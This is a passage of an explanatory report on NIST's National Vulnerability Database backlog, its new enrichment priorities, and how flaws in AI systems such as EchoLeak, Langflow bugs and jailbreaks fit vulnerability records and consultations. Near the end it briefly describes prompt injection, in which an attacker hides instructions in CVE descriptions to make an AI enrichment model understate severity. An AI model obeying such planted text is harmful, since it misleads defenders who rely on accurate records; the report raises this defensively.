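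### Why NIST gave up enriching every record

Until 2024, the NVD's analysts, who are contractors, generally kept up with new records. Their contract lapsed in February 2024. A larger company had bought the contractor, which could then no longer compete for a contract reserved for small businesses. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) found that NIST had known about this since July 2022. CISA, which had supplied about half of the NVD's funding in fiscal 2023 (nearly $3.8 million), also did not renew its funding. NIST signed a new contract in May 2024 but had no fully trained team until November.

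NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. The inspectors calculated that meeting this deadline would have required processing about 6,200 records a month, but the analysts have never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025.

Submissions to the CVE Program rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist who once managed the NVD, as telling a conference in April 2026 that "our ability to keep up is just not there".

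Since 15 April, NIST has prioritised three groups of records: flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" as defined under Executive Order 14028. It aims to enrich the first group within one business day. Other new records still appear in the NVD, but NIST does not schedule them for enrichment. It treats backlogged records from before March 2026 the same way. Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment of a record, and NIST will provide it if it has the resources.

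NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when a CNA has already supplied one. The inspectors had recommended this, partly because of a test they ran with three of their cybersecurity specialists. Two specialists scored each flaw in a random sample, and both scorers gave identical answers for only 8 of the 69 flaws they completed, or 12%. NIST replied that its analysts train for several months and that it double-checks every score. Practice probably helps, since the official teams in MITRE's medical-device comparison agreed more often, though still on a minority of flaws.

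The change removes a useful second score for AI flaws. For example, NIST scored EchoLeak lower than Microsoft did, but under the new practice readers would normally see only Microsoft's score.

### How much of the volume comes from AI

The CVE Program had published more than 67,000 records by mid-September 2026 and was forecast to publish 96,000 for the year, according to ITPro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026). If the forecast is right, NIST could enrich only about 44% of the year's records at its 2025 pace.

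ITPro attributes the growth to AI-assisted research, but these totals don't separate AI-found vulnerabilities from the rest. The CVE Program had also spent years recruiting more CNAs, which would have increased the number of records even without AI. NIST's lawyers told the inspectors that the backlog coincided with a surge of CVE records as AI spread. AI cannot explain why enrichment nearly stopped in February 2024, when the contract lapsed, but it may help explain why NIST has not caught up since.

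AI can also make an existing flaw more serious. Jay Gazlay, a CISA official, said in October that his team had used an advanced model to turn a relatively minor denial-of-service flaw into a way to run code remotely, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. A record that NIST had left at the lowest priority could therefore become urgent without anyone finding a new bug. Health-ISAC's *H-ISAC TLP White Hacking Healthcare August 13, 2026* (2026), a bulletin for healthcare security teams, says that AI can also combine several low-scoring flaws into one serious attack.

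### Whether AI frameworks miss the priority groups

*NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists categories of critical software, including network protection, remote access and backup products. A library counts as critical only when one of those products contains it and needs it to work. Flaws in other libraries, including AI frameworks (the libraries and tools that developers use to build AI systems), can still qualify for enrichment by NIST if attackers have exploited them or the federal government uses the affected software.

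Two flaws in Langflow, a tool for building applications on language models, could get different treatment from NIST. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig says in ITPro's *‘The economics of vulnerability discovery have changed’* that attackers exploited one, with a severity score of 9.3, on a large scale but left the other, scored 9.9, almost untouched. The table gives estimates of how NIST would treat these flaws and the earlier examples if they became public now.

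| Flaw | Exploitation | Use by federal agencies | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, scored 9.3 | Widespread, according to Sysdig | Unclear | Priority once CISA adds it to its catalogue |
| Langflow, scored 9.9 | Little or none | Unclear | Not scheduled, unless agencies use Langflow |
| PyTorch loading flaw | No catalogue entry | Almost certain | Priority |
| EchoLeak | No affected customers, according to Microsoft | Almost certain | Priority |
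| Fable 5 jailbreak | Not applicable | Not applicable | None, because it has no CVE record |

The claim that AI frameworks fall outside the priority groups is therefore too broad. It is most likely to be true of new frameworks that start-ups use but federal agencies do not. The loss of NIST's standardised product entries would particularly affect users of those frameworks, because CISA stopped producing such entries in December 2024 and no other federal body does. Security scanners would have to rely on whatever product name the CNA supplied.

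Priority also doesn't guarantee useful enrichment, as NIST's sparse additions to the EchoLeak and GitLab records showed. NIST can't enrich the jailbreak at all unless a CNA first assigns it a CVE ID.

### What NIST asked the public

NIST published its request for information on 12 August, with 30 questions and a closing date of 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). The questions fall into seven areas, which *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (ANSI, 2026) summarises. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) coordinates voluntary standards in the United States.

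| Area | What NIST wants to know | Room to discuss flaws in AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability management process | Where the bottlenecks are, and which tasks AI can do without human review | Little |
| Information dissemination | How to share vulnerability information promptly and responsibly | Some |
| Risk assessment and prioritisation | How AI can help rank flaws, and how the NVD can connect to other sources | Some |
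| Remediation | How to manage AI-generated fixes and catch bad ones | Little |
| Data and standards | Whether identifiers, product names and severity scores remain adequate | Most |
| Development processes | How AI tools can find and fix flaws during development | Little |
| Vision for the NVD | What the NVD should do over the next five years | Some |

Most of these areas treat AI as a tool, and the volume of AI-found vulnerabilities is a large part of why NIST is asking. None is specifically about flaws in AI systems. The area on data and standards comes closest to section 4(c) of the Secure AI Act, because it covers whether existing schemes are adequate in what ANSI calls an "AI-driven environment". In context, this phrase probably refers to AI tools that find flaws and process data about them. But a respondent could reasonably have raised EchoLeak's missing version number under this area,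 or pointed out that severity scores have no place for how often an attack works.

Respondents could also have raised AI flaws in less obvious areas of the consultation. One question is about connecting the NVD with disclosure programmes, according to *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026), a blog post from disclose.io, a project that promotes vulnerability disclosure. A respondent could have answered by describing jailbreak reports that never reach a CNA.

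NIST had already consulted separately on the security of AI agents in January, when its AI centre, CAISI, published the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Neither consultation clearly covers whether a flaw in an agent belongs in the vulnerability database.

### What respondents and other experts want

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, responded jointly with the Software Safety Institute. In *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek propose rebuilding the whole CVE ecosystem, arguing that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of managing vulnerabilities. They had earlier written *CVE at a Crossroads* (2025), a 25-year blueprint for the same system. NIST could not do this rebuilding alone, because it does not control the CVE Program.

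Other experts concentrated on the NVD's own work. Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that suppliers, CNAs, researchers and other qualified organisations should do the enrichment, and that the NVD should combine their data and put it in a consistent form. According to SecurityBrief UK, Swarnam of the security company ArmorCode also wants CNAs and software makers to take more responsibility for accurate records, and would supplement the existing severity scores with risk information that changes over time.

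This approach would reduce NIST's workload, but it would give AI suppliers more control over how the public sees their flaws. If NIST only collected and standardised suppliers' records, it would be less likely to notice omissions like those in Microsoft's record of EchoLeak.

Morin puts more emphasis on what defenders should be able to learn from the data. She wants the NVD to show how much a flaw matters in real systems, using current information that security software can act on. She also warned that attackers can use AI to turn a detailed advisory into exploit code. Some people already argue that publishing jailbreaks may help attackers more than defenders. That argument could therefore start to apply to ordinary software too, though defenders would still have a patch to install.

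The disclose.io post focuses more on whether outsiders could check AI-assisted enrichment. It warns that a model might assign a flaw to the wrong product versions with high confidence, or miss affected versions without anyone noticing. Later models trained on those records could repeat the mistakes. The post recommends that NIST publish error rates, label AI-generated data, provide an appeal process and keep human review wherever the data affects compliance decisions. These safeguards would matter even more for AI flaws, because records of such flaws are often sparse and experts disagree about how to classify them.

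### What NIST has done since

NIST had started building AI tools before the consultation closed. Booth and a colleague announced one, V-etalon, in NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* and said the agency would seek feedback on it through GitHub. On 17 September NIST held a webinar on using AI agents to enrich records, *The Development of an AI Agent Enrichment Workflow* (2026), which covered early results and problems NIST had found.

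Such a tool could itself be open to prompt injection. The disclose.io post points out that attackers can influence the text of CVE descriptions, which an enrichment model has to read. An attacker might hide an instruction in a description to make the model understate a flaw's severity.

NIST does not appear to have published a summary of the comments, or a plan based on them, since the deadline. In April it told the inspectors that it was drafting a strategic plan for the NVD and would finish it after hearing from users, so it will probably use the comments in that plan.

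NIST has made more visible progress on AI incidents. It published a report on a 14 May workshop attended by more than 400 people from government, industry, academia, standards bodies and civil society, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Participants described difficulties that people who find AI flaws also face. AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce, and the supplier may hold the records that an investigator needs.

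NIST now plans a standing group on managing AI incidents and wants to update its incident-response guidance, SP 800-61. The update could cover harm from misuse and malfunctions as well as attacks. This work overlaps with the definitions that H.R. 9333 would have NIST work on, but it mostly concerns what organisations do after an incident.

### Other projects dealing with the same load

The CVE Program has designed a pilot in which frontier AI researchers, who work with the most capable models, would become CNAs and assign CVE IDs to the flaws their tools find. This could save existing CNAs some work, but it would also send more records to the NVD. The Program would have to define the researchers' scope carefully to avoid conflicting with suppliers' right to decide first on flaws in their own products. The pilot might give AI companies useful experience with the numbering rules, but it does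 not settle whether they should assign IDs to prompt injections or jailbreaks in their own models.

In a white paper covered by ITPro in September 2026, CISA proposed moving the CVE Program from a "growth era" to a "quality era". The proposed framework covers governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. Better content would have helped people who read Microsoft's one-sentence description of EchoLeak. But if CISA defined quality as a complete set of product and version fields, a good record of a flaw in a hosted AI service could look deficient.

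The framework's critics mostly support its aims but doubt that it will change much. Cian Heasley of the consultancy Acumen Cyber noted that it sets no deadlines and gives outsiders no benchmarks for measuring CISA's progress. Eylam Milner, whose company Echo is a CNA, wants clearer ownership and enforcement. McKee pointed out that better records would not end the Program's dependence on a single funding source. The Program's contract nearly lapsed in April 2025 before CISA extended it for 11 months.

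Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse platform meant to help find and fix vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure using advanced AI models. Gazlay said it was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, with AI sorting the incoming reports. If, for illustration, it received 200,000 cases and a fifth led to new CVE records, that would add 40,000 records, almost as many as NIST enriched in 2025. Faster discovery could therefore undo much of the benefit of faster enrichment.

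Gazlay cautioned against treating every finding as urgent, saying he needs proof before telling anyone to act and that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored". Requiring proof is sensible for ordinary software, where a working exploit is often enough. But a sorting system built on the same test could handle AI flaws badly. It might discard a prompt injection that failed on the first attempt, or give a jailbreak low priority because it threatened no particular system. The disclose.io post's concern about hostile text in CVE descriptions would also apply to the reports that Gold Eagle's AI reads.

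Open-source developers are working on their own solution. *New work in OpenSSF*, a message about a project at the Open Source Security Foundation, proposes a service built on OSV, which Google runs. Developers would report a flaw once, and the service would forward the report to other databases. This could be useful for conventional bugs in AI frameworks, whose handling would then depend less on NIST's priorities.

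### Whether NIST could run the review now

NIST can bring people together, as the May workshop showed, and it has staff who understand both AI security and vulnerability reporting. Booth, for instance, managed the NVD for seven years and now works on a platform for testing machine-learning systems and on the identity of AI agents. But the NVD consultation also depends on people like him, and NIST would have to take some of their time away from it.

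Money would also be a constraint. The inspectors estimated that NIST could free up about $800,000 over two years by producing fewer severity scores. That is about $400,000 a year, a little over half the annual cost of the three employees that the Congressional Budget Office assumed for H.R. 9720. NIST will probably need most of that money for enrichment.

NIST would also have an interest in the result, because a review of AI flaws would have to consider whether NIST's own database handles them well. NTIA, by contrast, convened discussions about other organisations' practices. NIST accepted all six of the inspectors' recommendations, but its lawyers called the draft report incomplete and unfair. An outside chair, or a separate group to assess enrichment, would make the findings easier to trust.

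Some participants might be sceptical. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General surveyed cybersecurity professionals who had signed a 2024 open letter about the NVD. Of those who replied, 90% were dissatisfied with how often NIST gave updates on the backlog, and 75% relied on the database less than before. Respondents had already complained publicly, so they are not typical of all users. Even so, 80% thought the NVD provided unique data, which gives them a reason to take part.

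The consultation could not serve as the review. Respondents wrote separately and did not have to discuss their disagreements or reach a joint judgment on the standards. NIST also posts comments publicly without redaction, so a finder could not safely include details of an unfixed jailbreak, and a researcher who works under a pseudonym might not have responded.

The consultation could still be a first step. NTIA's disclosure process also began with a request for comments. NIST could pick out the comments that mention flaws in AI systems, add cases from CAISI's consultation on agents, and ask several CNAs to process the same set of cases. It could do this without waiting for Congress, though it would need to collect sensitive cases privately.
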